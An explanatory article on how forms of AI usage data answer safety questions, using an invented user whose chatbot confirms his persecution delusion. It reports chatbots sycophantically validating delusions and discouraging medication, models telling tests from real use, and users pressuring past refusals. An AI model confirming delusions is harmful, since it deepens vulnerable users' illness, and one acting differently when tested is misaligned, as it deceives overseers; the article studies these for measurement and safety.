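# Matching forms of AI usage data to the safety questions they can answer

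## What counts as AI usage data, and what can it be asked?

AI usage data are records of how people use AI systems after release: what they type, what the system answers, what an AI agent does on their behalf, and what users or the people around them report afterwards. The companies that run the systems hold most of these records, because people talk to chatbots in private and, unlike on social media, leave no public trace. Safety researchers want the records so they can distinguish harms that actually happen from those that are only possible. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a paper for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US civil-liberties group, described how researchers had found many ways in which a chatbot might mislead a voter or a patient but had almost no way to find out how often this happened.

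Nicholas used "usage data" mainly to mean chat logs and metadata such as timestamps, session identifiers, model versions and refusals. The range now also includes counts and summaries that companies publish from their logs, and action logs from AI agents, which can run code or send mail for a user. Some studies also link a person's usage to their answers on a questionnaire. Complaints count as usage data too, since a complaint may be the only record that starts with the harm and can be traced back to the chat.

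### One case, six records

Suppose Colin, who works in an insurance office, develops the delusion that his colleagues are having him followed. He discusses it with a chatbot almost every night from 2 March to 5 April. The chatbot responds cautiously at first, but then begins to confirm the delusion.

What an analyst can learn from those five weeks depends on which of five things the record includes. The first is the text of the conversations. The second is a persistent user identifier, a code that stays the same across conversations, so that forty conversations with Colin do not look like conversations with forty people. The third is a denominator, the total out of which the analyst counts cases, such as everyone who used the chatbot that week. The fourth is the order of events, which shows whether the chatbot's confirmation came before or after Colin's certainty. The fifth is outcomes outside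 the chat, at his office, in his family or at his doctor's.

A **raw transcript** is the full text of a conversation. In Colin's transcript for 4 March, he mentions a silver car that was behind him twice that week, and the chatbot answers that two sightings on a commuter road are probably chance. On 19 March he sends eleven number plates and the chatbot replies, "You're not imagining this. There is a pattern here." In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied raw transcripts containing 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The transcripts came from 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that their chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Each log belonged to one person, so the researchers could read across that person's conversations, which they could not have done with a mixed set of transcripts from unnamed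 users.

A **flag aggregate** is a count or rate of the messages, conversations or users that an automatic classifier marked as showing some behaviour. Colin's third week appears only as part of a line such as "Week of 16 March, possible psychosis or mania: 7 of 10,000 active users, 50 of 500,000 messages", where he is one of the seven users. The counts are invented, but they match the rates in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimated that about 0.07% of users active in a given week and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania. Because the behaviour is so rare, classifier mistakes can change the figure considerably.

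A **cluster summary** is a short machine-written description of a group of similar conversations, which a company releases without the conversations. The one covering Colin's might read: "Users ask whether traffic and office events prove that colleagues are following them; the assistant agrees with growing certainty. 0.02% of conversations." In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) ran 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude through the company's summarising system, called Clio until 2026 and now Anthropic Insights. One of the resulting summaries, much like Colin's, describes users who took technical glitches and workplace encounters as proof of organised stalking, while the assistant answered with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". The summary mentions that the stories escalated, which preserves some sense of order. But privacy restrictions confined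 the study to single chats, so Colin's five weeks would appear in it as separate, unlinked conversations. When Anthropic (2026) let three outside research groups put their own questions to the system, the groups saw only the final categories and the percentage of conversations in each.

**Agent telemetry** is a log of what an AI agent did, including tool calls, approvals, interruptions, errors and timings. By late March Colin has connected the assistant to his mail, and one line of his log might read: "1 April, 23:14:07; event 12; tool: send email; decision: accept; success: true; 640 ms." The email accuses his manager of having him followed, but the line doesn't show that. Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the documentation for logs from its Cowork agent, lists nearly the same fields, plus session and account identifiers and a counter that puts events in order. By default the log omits what the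 user typed, but it always includes the user's email address. Identifiers are less complete when other firms build Claude into their own software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the company cannot reliably group such requests into sessions or tell whether the financial trades its model orders go through.

A **survey-linked panel** is a group of users whose usage records researchers link to their questionnaire answers, usually from more than one round. Colin's entry might be: "Participant 2207. 'I have people I can talk to': agree on 6 March, disagree on 3 April. Conversations in between: 61, of which 34 carry the label 'distress'." Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) linked the two kinds of data for OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, though with a single round of questions. They invited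 users to answer eleven questions in a pop-up, received 4,076 responses, and used an internal identifier to link each response to classifier labels on that person's voice conversations. They kept the labels but did not store the conversations for the study.

The last example is a **user report**, which is a complaint, rating or incident account that someone chose to submit. Colin's sister wrote, "My brother has stopped going to work. The chatbot told him his manager is behind it, and he believes it over us." The person reporting need not be the user. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) includes non-users affected by a system among those who might report, such as the patients of a health worker who relies on it. Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* reproduces a closely similar real complaint, which a mother in Utah sent to the US Federal Trade Commission.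 She wrote that ChatGPT was advising her son, who was in the middle of a delusional breakdown, not to take his prescribed medication. The commission had redacted the complaints, and Gizmodo could not verify them.

The grid below sets out what each form usually keeps. Individual datasets vary.

| Form | Text | Persistent user identifier | Denominator | Order of events | Outcomes outside the chat |
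|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw transcript | Yes | Only if the collection groups chats by person | Only if the sample comes from a known total | Yes within a chat; across chats if dated and linked | Only what the user mentions |
| Flag aggregate | No | No | Yes | No, apart from trends between periods | No |
| Cluster summary | Paraphrase only | No | Usually, as a share of conversations | Roughly, within a chat | Only what users mention |
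| Agent telemetry | Often off by default | Yes within one product | Yes, all logged actions or sessions | Yes, to the second | Whether an action ran, seldom what followed |
| Survey-linked panel | Usually labels only | Yes | Yes, but only the panel's members | Yes, by date and survey round | Yes, as the user reports them |
| User report | Fragments, if the reporter quotes them | Rarely | No | As the reporter recalls it | Yes, as the reporter tells them |

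The identifier column matters more than it may seem. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit that advised the family's lawyers in a lawsuit over a sixteen-year-old's suicide, argues that some important patterns emerge only over many sessions. No single session would have contained the change described in the court filings, which say the boy began using ChatGPT for homework in late 2024 and came to treat it as a confidant over the following months.

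### Four questions about Colin

A *prevalence question* asks how often a defined behaviour occurs in a defined population and period. For example, what share of the people who used this chatbot in the week of 16 March received a reply confirming a delusional belief? The answer is a proportion, and Colin adds one to its numerator.

Now suppose the company tracks suicide and self-harm but has never thought of delusions. A *discovery question* is about which harmful patterns exist that nobody has yet defined. The answer is one or more descriptions, without a percentage. Moore and colleagues developed their 28 categories largely by reading the logs. They found a user who had the chatbot write a ritual message to preserve its personality, then pasted the message into one new conversation after another. Nobody would probably have thought to write a classifier for that behavior before seeing it.

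A *longitudinal question* is about how the same users change over time. For example, 3 of Colin's 60 messages (5%) might be about being followed in his first week, and 140 of 200 (70%) in his fifth. This change is measured within one user, so it would be the same whether he were the only such user or one of a million.

A *causal question* is about what would have happened to the same users if the AI, or their use of it, had been different. Colin misses nine days of work over the five weeks. If he would have missed six with a chatbot that kept calling the silver car a coincidence, the confirmations caused him to miss three more. Causal questions are hard to answer because nobody observes the six. The comparison also has to be specified, because with no chatbot at all Colin might have taken his number plates to an online forum that agreed with him and missed ten days.

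The four answers can support different conclusions. Cases like Colin's may be very rare even if the effect on him is large. Or he may get steadily worse over five weeks because of an illness that began in February, with the chatbot making no difference.

### What to count, out of what, and who is missing

OpenAI's two rates differ sevenfold although they describe the same week of the same product. The difference comes from the *unit of analysis*, which is what the analyst counts, such as a message, a conversation, a user in a given week or an agent's action. In the invented week above, 10,000 people send 50 messages each. One flagged message makes its sender a flagged user, but Colin and the six others also send many messages about dinner and car insurance, which all count toward the message total. The user rate is closer to how many people may need help, and the message rate is closer to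 how much of the traffic a safeguard would have to catch, so neither is the one true rate.

The unit also includes the time period. For a product with a stable set of users and a weekly rate of 0.07%, the yearly rate is also 0.07% if the same people show signs every week. If an entirely new group does so each week, the yearly rate is 52 times as high, about 3.6%.

Similar figures may measure very different things. Sharma and colleagues rated 0.076% of Claude conversations as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, which is close to OpenAI's 0.07%. But they counted conversations, while OpenAI counted people. They also rated what the exchange could lead to, focusing mainly on the assistant's confirmations and fabrications, whereas OpenAI looked for signs of illness in the user. With agents, the choice of unit can change the picture of who the users are. If the unit is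 the tool call, a coding job with 300 file edits counts 300 times and Colin's email to his manager counts once. Software engineering makes up nearly half of the tool calls that Anthropic sampled from its public interface, and the company points out that long chains of actions weigh more heavily in such a sample.

A count cannot be converted to a rate without a denominator. The Federal Trade Commission received 93 complaints about ChatGPT in roughly a year, some of them about cancelling a subscription. Dividing 93 by ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users gives the rate of complaints to one US agency, but not the rate of harm, because nobody knows how many people were harmed for each person who complained.

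*Selection bias* is error that arises when the people or conversations in the data differ from those the question is about. Moore and colleagues found delusional thinking in 15.5% of their users' messages, more than a thousand times OpenAI's 0.01%. The definitions differ, but most of the gap must come from who is in the data. Many of the 19 users came from a support group for people whom chatbots had harmed, and the researchers excluded logs that showed no evidence of delusion. This is a sensible way to study how such conversations unfold, and the researchers acknowledge that the sample is not representative. Collecting another million messages in the same way would not reduce the bias.

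The bias can be less obvious. Phang and colleagues surveyed users about a voice feature that OpenAI had first offered only on phones, but the survey pop-up appeared only on the website, and people could ignore it. Sharma and colleagues found that, among Claude conversations on which users left feedback, those with moderate or severe potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions received more thumbs-up than average. Colin would very likely have given a thumbs-up during the week of the number plates.

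### Why laboratory tests do not replace usage data

Scoring a chatbot's replies to a thousand users like Colin would be simpler. Developers run such tests before release, and they are useful, but someone has to choose the prompts. *DelusionEval* (2026) uses 677 conversation histories from the transcripts of 18 people who reported delusional spirals, and current chatbots still show the worrying behaviours on it. It measures what a model does once a conversation has reached that point, but not how many conversations reach it. OpenAI picks its hardest test cases because they are likely to produce bad replies. On one such set of mental-health conversations, an earlier GPT-5 model gave compliant answers 27% of the time and its successor 92%. The company warns that error rates on these tests do not represent average traffic, so the 27% does not mean that ChatGPT mishandled three in four distressed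 users.

Models can also detect that they are being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a mixture of transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A score of 0.89 means that a model given one transcript of each kind rates the test transcript as more likely to be a test about nine times in ten. The researchers did not measure whether models consider whether they are being tested without being asked, or behave better when they do, though other studies have found models doing both.

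Replaying real conversations avoids much of this. For *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), OpenAI researchers removed the last reply from past ChatGPT conversations and had a new model write its own. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these replays as tests, compared with 5.4% of real traffic and nearly 100% of items from traditional test sets such as the coding benchmark SWE-Bench. The method needs a large stock of usage data, about 1.3 million conversations in this case. It also regenerates one reply at a time, so it could not show how a new model would behave over five weeks with Colin. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour rarer than about one message in 200,000, and still relies on deliberately hard tests for that.

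## How common is a given harm?

Researchers outside AI companies usually cannot answer this question. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) analysed 185 self-selected accounts of mental health harm that people linked to chatbots. It had no surveillance data on such harms and did not try to estimate their prevalence. The available rates come from developers, mostly as flag aggregates.

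Some of the newest estimates come from Anthropic, which sampled 1 million Claude conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, leaving about 639,000. One classifier identified conversations in which people sought personal guidance, and another flagged sycophancy, such as Claude dropping a position when challenged or praising an idea more than it deserved. According to results quoted by the programmer and blogger Willison (2026), 9% of guidance conversations contained sycophancy, but the share was 25% for relationships and 38% for spirituality. OpenAI published its first report on teenage users in October 2026. Fewer than 2% of these users spent more than three hours at a stretch on ChatGPT, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news article that draws on Reuters.

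OpenAI can calculate the 2% figure from timestamps if it knows which users are teenagers, though it partly guesses this. Measuring sycophancy requires classifying the meaning of what was said, and a classifier will sometimes be wrong. These mistakes are a minor problem when the rate is 9%. The most serious mental-health cases are roughly a hundred times rarer, so mistakes can outnumber the real cases.

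### From a definition to a percentage

The Claude study by Sharma and colleagues documents the whole process, starting with a written definition. A conversation has severe "reality distortion potential" if, for instance, the assistant explicitly confirms a delusion or supplies fabricated information, and the user rarely pushes back. In one example from the instructions, a user claims to predict Bitcoin from the phases of the moon and wants to invest his life savings, and the assistant tells him his 85% accuracy is really impressive. Role-play does not count if the user knows it is role-play. To set the boundaries between levels, a researcher rated borderline cases generated by a Claude model until the model judged the boundaries clear enough.

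These choices partly determine the measured rate. Colin's chatbot would probably qualify as severe on 19 March, when it tells him there is a pattern in his number plates. A similar case is rated only as moderate in the instructions. In that case, a user thinks a neighbour is spying through his television, and the assistant replies once that this is "absolutely possible". Confident claims about what another person secretly feels, such as "She definitely wants you", also count. So the study's rate covers more than delusions, and a stricter definition would have given a lower rate.

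A cheap model then screens the conversations, because running a strong model on all of them is expensive. Claude Haiku 4.5 screened 1,499,397 randomly sampled conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. It discarded those with negligible relevance, such as purely technical work, and those in which the user showed malicious intent. That left 110,233, or 7.35%.

A stronger classifier, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each remaining conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe on seven scales. Three scales cover the potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, value judgements or actions. The other four cover circumstances that might make such distortion more likely: treating the AI as an authority, attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability. The rate comes from these ratings. The pipeline's two remaining stages show what the cases look like: Opus described the behaviour in the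 conversations, and the system grouped the descriptions into cluster summaries.

The harm's rate is then the number of conversations that show it divided by the number sampled. The 0.076% rate for severe reality distortion potential corresponds to about 1,140 of the sampled conversations. Severe vulnerability was more common, at roughly one conversation in 300. Sharma and colleagues calculated that, at the 0.076% rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 with severe reality distortion potential.

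The last step is an interval. The researchers used the Wilson method, a standard way of putting 95% limits around a proportion. With a sample this large it gives nearly the same result as the textbook formula:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

For a rate of 0.076% in a sample of 1.5 million conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.072% to 0.08%. It shows how much the rate would typically vary if the researchers drew another random 1.5 million conversations from the same week and ran the same classifiers on them. It doesn't account for classifier errors, because the same classifiers would make the same kinds of mistake on the new sample.

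### When the mistakes outnumber the cases

*Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that a classifier flags. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. *Precision* is the share of its flags that are true cases, and it depends on both the classifier and how common the harm is.

Suppose an assistant confirms a delusion in 1,000 of a million conversations, a true rate of 0.1%. A classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 900 of these and misses 100. Even with 99.9% specificity, it also wrongly flags 999 of the other 999,000 conversations. The false positives might include a novelist's chapter about a man followed by strangers, or a message from a woman whose former husband really is following her. The company counts 1,899 flags, a rate of 0.19%, which is nearly double the true rate. Precision is 900 out of 1,899, so under half the flags are right.

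Someone who knows the two error rates can undo the damage. Write p for the true rate, q for the flagged share, and Se and Sp for sensitivity and specificity. The flags consist of the true cases that the classifier caught and the non-cases that it got wrong:

q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives the correction, which epidemiologists know as the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use for medical screening tests:

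p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

In the example, that is (0.001899 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.000899 / 0.899 = 0.1%, the true rate.

The estimate is most sensitive to error in the numerator, where the formula subtracts one very small number from another. If the specificity is 99.85%, the same 1,899 flags imply a true rate of only about 0.04%. The table varies only the specificity, with the number of flags and the 90% sensitivity held fixed.

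| Specificity | True rate implied by 1,899 flags in a million | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 99.95% | 0.16% | 74% |
| 99.90% | 0.10% | 47% |
| 99.85% | 0.04% | 21% |
| 99.81% | about 0 | about 0 |

Sensitivity matters much less than specificity here. If sensitivity were 70% instead of 90%, with specificity at 99.9%, the corrected rate would rise from 0.10% to 0.13%. An error of 0.05 percentage points in specificity would change the corrected rate by more than that.

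False positives distort the measured rate much less when the behaviour is common. If Anthropic's sycophancy classifier had 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity (invented figures), correcting the measured rate of 9% for classifier error would still give 9%. At 95% specificity, the corrected rate would fall to 4.7%, though the 38% rate for spirituality would hardly change. For a harm with a true rate of 0.1%, a classifier with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would flag 10,890 conversations per million, and only 8% of those flags would be correct.

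False alarms also distort comparisons over time. If the true rate halves from 0.1% to 0.05%, the flagged share falls only from 0.19% to 0.145%, so a safeguard that halved the harm would seem to have cut it by about a quarter. Switching to a classifier with 99.85% specificity would raise the flagged share from 0.19% to 0.24% even if users and the chatbot behaved as before.

### Reading the flags and hunting for misses

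Checking a sample of flagged conversations takes far less work than measuring specificity directly. Estimating specificity to within 0.05 percentage points would require hand-checking around 15,000 harmless conversations. Suppose instead that reviewers draw 400 of the 1,899 flagged conversations at random and judge 190 to be true cases. Precision is then 47.5%, give or take 5 points, and the classifier has caught true cases in 0.19% × 0.475, or 0.09%, of conversations. Reading even 50 flagged conversations would usually be enough to tell the second row of the table from the third.

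The reviewers have to draw these flags from ordinary traffic because precision depends on how common the harm is. Test sets often contain as many cases as non-cases, and on such a set the classifier above, with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, would have a precision of 99% instead of 8%.

Precision doesn't account for the cases the classifier missed. Reviewers have to find those by reading unflagged conversations, nearly all of which are harmless. Suppose they read 3,000 at random and find no real cases. If one unflagged conversation in 1,000 were a real case, the chance of finding none would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. So at the usual 95% confidence, the rate of real cases among unflagged conversations could still be as high as 0.1%. That would be roughly 1,000 missed cases per million conversations, in addition to the 900 the classifier caught, so its sensitivity could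 be anywhere from 47% to 100%. Lowering the upper bound to 0.01% would require reading 30,000 unflagged conversations without finding a real case.

Reviewer errors matter more in this search than in the review of flagged conversations. A reviewer who wrongly labels 1 in 100 harmless conversations as harmful will report about 30 false misses in those 3,000. That is an apparent miss rate of 1%, ten times the true rate of the harm, so a second person needs to check every supposed miss.

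Reviewers can search more efficiently by concentrating on conversations that the classifier almost flagged, where misses should be more common, and weighting the results to account for this. A company can also run its expensive model on a sample of conversations that its cheap one didn't flag. Both methods tend to miss cases that look harmless to every model. No sample of separate conversations, however large, will reveal risks that emerge only across several conversations, a problem that OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes.

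Testers can also plant cases and check whether the system detects them. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026), testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts, each linked to a parent's account. They received no alerts. If each account were an independent trial, zero alerts in twelve trials would imply a detection rate below about 22%, at 95% confidence.

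OpenAI disputed the test. According to 凤凰网, a spokesperson said that linking accounts and activating the alerts can take hours, and that most of the tests may have finished before the alerts were active. Common Sense Media, the non-profit behind the assessment, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and still produced no timely alert. Only accounts with several weeks of sensitive conversations had triggered any alerts. Planted cases test everything from account set-up to the message on a parent's phone, so when no message arrives, testers cannot tell whether the classifier or something else failed. They are still one of the few ways outsiders can check for missed cases.

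### OpenAI's weekly estimates

OpenAI published the best-known rates in October 2025. Its updates in February 2026 (*An update on our mental health-related work*) and May 2026 contained no new rates.

| Behaviour | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of ideation or intent) |
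| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

With roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, 0.07% is 560,000 people and 0.15% is 1.2 million. Adding the rows would count some people twice, because the categories overlap. In the suicide row, only the message rate includes implicit signs, so dividing one rate by the other would not show how concentrated such messages are.

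OpenAI called the figures an initial analysis and warned that they might change materially as its definitions and methods developed. In a footnote, it explained that catching a useful share of the real cases means tolerating some false positives. It compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where the test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

OpenAI did not say whether it had subtracted false positives from the 560,000, and it published no precision, sensitivity, sample size or confidence interval. The true number is the flagged number multiplied by precision and divided by sensitivity. If half the flags were wrong and the classifier missed half the real cases, the errors would cancel and 0.07% would be correct. If half the flags were wrong but the classifier missed few real cases, the true rate would be nearer 0.04%. If few flags were wrong but it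 missed most real cases, the true rate could be several times higher than 0.07%.

If ChatGPT's users average 50 messages a week, as in the invented week with Colin, and the same classifier produced both columns, then that week's 50 flagged messages came from only 7 users. Random errors would have been spread across nearly 50 users. So something about those 7 users is triggering the classifier repeatedly, and random error cannot explain most of the psychosis figure. Systematic error still could, because a novelist whose hero hears voices will trigger the classifier chapter after chapter.

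Press coverage tends to drop the qualifications. OpenAI wrote that some users indicated "possible signs" of psychosis or mania. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* says they "show signs" of it, which treats users flagged by a classifier as if they had been diagnosed.

OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 model responses to serious mental health situations, and they agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. This figure helps in judging claims about the chatbot's behaviour, such as the finding that a new GPT-5 model gave 39% fewer undesired responses than GPT-4o in challenging mental-health conversations. It doesn't measure whether clinicians would agree that a user showed signs of psychosis, and OpenAI gave no figure for that.

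Judging from typed messages whether a stranger is manic is probably no easier than grading a reply. If two reviewers disagreed on a quarter of 400 flags, precision might be 35% if both reviewers must confirm a case and 60% if one is enough. That gap is much wider than the sampling error of 5 points, and the reviewers would need a clearer definition of mania to close it, because reading more flags would not help.

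### Can the validation carry a rate of 0.076%?

Sharma and colleagues disclosed much more about their classifiers, so readers can check how reliable the 0.076% figure is. One human labeller rated 50 conversations on the seven scales, which gave 350 ratings to compare with Opus's. Opus matched the human rating exactly in 74% of cases and came within one severity level in 96%.

The "within one severity level" score counts a moderate conversation rated severe as a success, though this is the kind of mistake that matters for a rate of severe cases. The study's breakdown of reality distortion covers 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe, about 6,060 of them moderate and 1,140 severe. If one in ten of the moderate conversations belonged a level higher, the severe rate would be 0.116%. If half the severe ones belonged a level lower, it would be 0.038%. The within-one score would still be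 100% in either case.

Larger mistakes could also matter. The screening stage helps, because Opus saw only 110,233 conversations and rated about 1% of them as severe for reality distortion. To trust the count, one would want to know that Opus wrongly gives that rating to far fewer than 1% of the conversations it sees. The sample is too small to show this, because only 50 of the 350 ratings concern reality distortion. Even if Opus had wrongly called none of those 50 severe, the true error rate could be as high as 6%. The sample also deliberately included extra severe cases, which leaves even fewer non-severe ones that could reveal a false alarm.

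In a separate check on 5,000 conversations, the screening model kept almost 90% of those to which Opus gave any moderate or severe rating. A case that both models overlook therefore doesn't count as a miss. The conversations came from users who had left a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the same source the researchers used for their trend over time. The screening model discarded 78% of this feedback data and almost 93% of ordinary traffic, so the two contain different mixes of conversations.

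Taking the result at face value has an odd consequence. The screener lost 11.7% of the conversations with moderate or severe distortion potential. If it lost the same share of the severe reality distortion cases, the corrected rate would be 0.076 / 0.883, or 0.086%. That is already outside the interval of 0.072% to 0.08%, after correcting for a single known error. (The true correction may be smaller, since the screener lost fewer of the more serious conversations.)

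The study's cluster summaries are somewhat reassuring, since assistants that write "CONFIRMED" to users with persecution stories are far from borderline cases. But Opus wrote both the ratings and the descriptions underlying the summaries, so it could misread a conversation the same way in both. The researchers also noticed during development that summaries did not always match their conversations. In one case, the summaries did expose a false alarm. Some conversations had been flagged because the user treated the AI as a master, but the user had actually made the AI call him master.

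The study's privacy rules ruled out the obvious remedy, which was to read a few hundred of the 1,140 severe conversations. Only automated classifiers processed the ordinary traffic, and the human labeller worked on conversations with user feedback.

Sharma and colleagues caution against reading their results as high-precision estimates, but they were less careful about what they called actualised distortion, where the conversation contains signs that, for instance, the user adopted a false belief and acted on it. They found it in 0.048% of conversations and argued that this is probably a lower bound, because many people never return to tell the chatbot what happened. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but false alarms would inflate the rate. The researchers had checked the classifier for this category on only a handful of real examples. They reasoned that a classifier prone to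 false alarms would have flagged many spurious cases in the larger dataset they had searched. This is reasonable as a rough check, but to support a rate of 0.048%, it would have to reveal false alarms even if they occurred in fewer than one in 2,000 conversations.

The study is decent evidence that severe reality distortion occurs in a small fraction of 1% of Claude conversations, but weak evidence on whether the rate is 0.03% or 0.15%. Its comparisons between subjects are more reliable. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe distortion potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those on software development, and an error of a few hundredths of a percentage point could not produce that gap. The overall rate therefore depends heavily on what people use a chatbot for. Software made up around 40% of the sample, so a company whose users mostly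 want relationship advice should expect a higher rate even with an identical model.

### What to publish with a rate

A reader needs the definition of the harm, with examples that do and don't meet it, as well as the unit, the period and the denominator, including whatever the screening removed. The company should report the uncorrected number of flags so that others can recalculate the estimate with different error rates. The most useful addition would be the classifier's precision on a random sample of flags from the same traffic. The next most useful would be how many unflagged conversations people reviewed, how they chose them, what they found and how often two reviewers agreed. If the classifier has changed since the last figure, the company should run both versions on the same conversations and report the difference.

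A company can report this briefly. For the invented example, it could write: "We sampled 1,000,000 conversations at random from the week of 16 March. Our classifier flagged 1,899. Two clinicians read 400 of the flagged conversations and confirmed 190, after initially disagreeing on 52. They also read 3,000 unflagged conversations and found no cases. We estimate the true rate is between 0.08% and 0.2%." The lower figure assumes that the classifier missed no cases and that its precision is at the bottom of the estimated range. The upper figure uses the top of that range and adds 0.1% for cases the classifier could have missed even though the clinicians found none in the 3,000 unflagged conversations.

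Only the wider range contains the true rate of 0.1%, though an estimate of 0.19% with a sampling interval of 0.18% to 0.20% looks more impressive. At two minutes per conversation, the two clinicians would need about 227 hours in total, including 200 hours for unflagged conversations.

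## What harms are occurring that nobody has thought to count?

A classifier counts only what someone has already defined, so somebody has to notice a new harm before it can be counted. Moore and colleagues did this by reading the logs of 19 people, but nobody can read a week of a large chatbot's traffic. Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a method in which language models do most of the reading.

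### How Anthropic Insights groups conversations

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) described the system that Anthropic now calls Insights. A researcher writes a question, such as "What task is the user working on?", and a Claude model answers it for every conversation in the sample. In the 2024 version, answers could be at most two sentences long and had to omit names. For one of Colin's evenings, the answer might be "The user asked whether repeated sightings of the same car meant that someone was following him."

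The researcher's question largely determines what they can discover. If it is about the user's task, Colin's conversation might be grouped with requests to analyse lists. If it is about what the assistant said of other people, his conversation would be grouped closer to those about spying neighbours. The researcher can also screen the sample first with a yes-or-no question. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic screened for conversations even loosely related to US politics or voting.

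The system tallies answers to multiple-choice questions, but it has to group open-ended answers by meaning. It first turns each one into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The 2024 version used 768 numbers per answer. The numbers work like coordinates, so sentences with similar meanings lie close together even if they share few words. "The user suspected that colleagues were tracking her movements" should lie near the sentence about Colin. "The user asked how to follow a car's service schedule" should lie further away, although it also mentions following and a car.

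An algorithm called *k-means* then sorts these points into groups. The analyst chooses the number of groups, k, which can be many thousands. The algorithm places k centres among the points, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Every conversation ends up in exactly one group, even if it resembles nothing else in the sample. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because they could help someone work out how much coordinated abuse would go unnoticed.

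Next, Anthropic's system removes groups with too few conversations or too few accounts, so that rare topics, which might be specific to individuals, stay hidden. If Colin were the only user with such conversations, the system would remove his group however many evenings he spent on them. A Claude model then names and describes each remaining group. In 2024 it read 50 random answers from inside the group and 50 from just outside, to tell the group apart from its neighbours. Finally, a model scores each description for privacy, and the system removes any that might identify a person or a small organisation. Tamkin and colleagues estimated the cost of a run on 100,000 conversations at about $49.

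Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) published one of the first outside studies to use the system, *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*. They screened 249,834 Claude conversations for moments of friction, such as misunderstandings or wrong outputs, and found some in about half. They then asked how the user responded. One of the 88 resulting clusters is named "Escalates pressure to bypass refusals", and its description mentions urgency, emotional stakes and appeals to authority. The question didn't mention refusals, so this is the kind of lead a safety team would hope to get from an open-ended question.

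### What Anthropic found in 2024

Anthropic's safety staff, unlike its researchers, use the system without the minimum group sizes or the final privacy check, and a few authorised people can trace a suspicious cluster back to accounts.

In one large cluster, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. A classifier that judges one conversation at a time would probably have missed this scheme. In another cluster, many accounts used an identical, complex prompt structure for sexually explicit role-play. The system also led investigators to accounts reselling access to Claude. Tamkin and colleagues note that several of these schemes would have evaded simple text matching.

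The researchers also used clusters to look for mistakes in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each of 500,000 sampled conversations was, and the researchers compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. Where they disagreed, the classifiers often flagged harmless requests, including help with job applications and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. The classifiers also missed many translations of sexually explicit text and flagged only 31% of a cluster of "unconstrained" role-play on sensitive themes.

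These comparisons suggest ways to improve the classifiers, but they don't give error rates, because they rely on another model's ratings. Those ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with people's ratings of the same 200 conversations. The abuse in the paper was also of kinds that Anthropic already banned, such as spam and explicit content. Colin breaks no rule, so a search for rule-breakers would not find him. A researcher would be more likely to find him by asking what the assistant did.

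### Why a cluster's size is not a rate

Anthropic advises against dividing the number of conversations reported for a cluster by the sample size and publishing the result. This advice appears in guidance that it wrote for its outside partners and released in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

Claude will answer a question about a conversation even when the conversation contains nothing relevant. In Anthropic's example, a question about users' attitudes to running could lead Claude to decide that someone dislikes running because they asked for book recommendations. Suppose a researcher asks Claude what the assistant did wrong in each of 250,000 conversations, and the assistant did something wrong in 1% of them. If the question has no "nothing notable" option, the output will contain 250,000 faults, of which 247,500 are trivial or invented. Anthropic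 removed one question from an Oxford group's results because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading clusters.

The labels are also exaggerated. Claude is prompted to describe harmful behaviour specifically, with a slight preference for names that do so, and it tends to name a problem when it has doubts. Ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice", and a correct answer without caveats "overconfidence". A label emphasises the most worrying conversations in its cluster, so most of the others may be milder.

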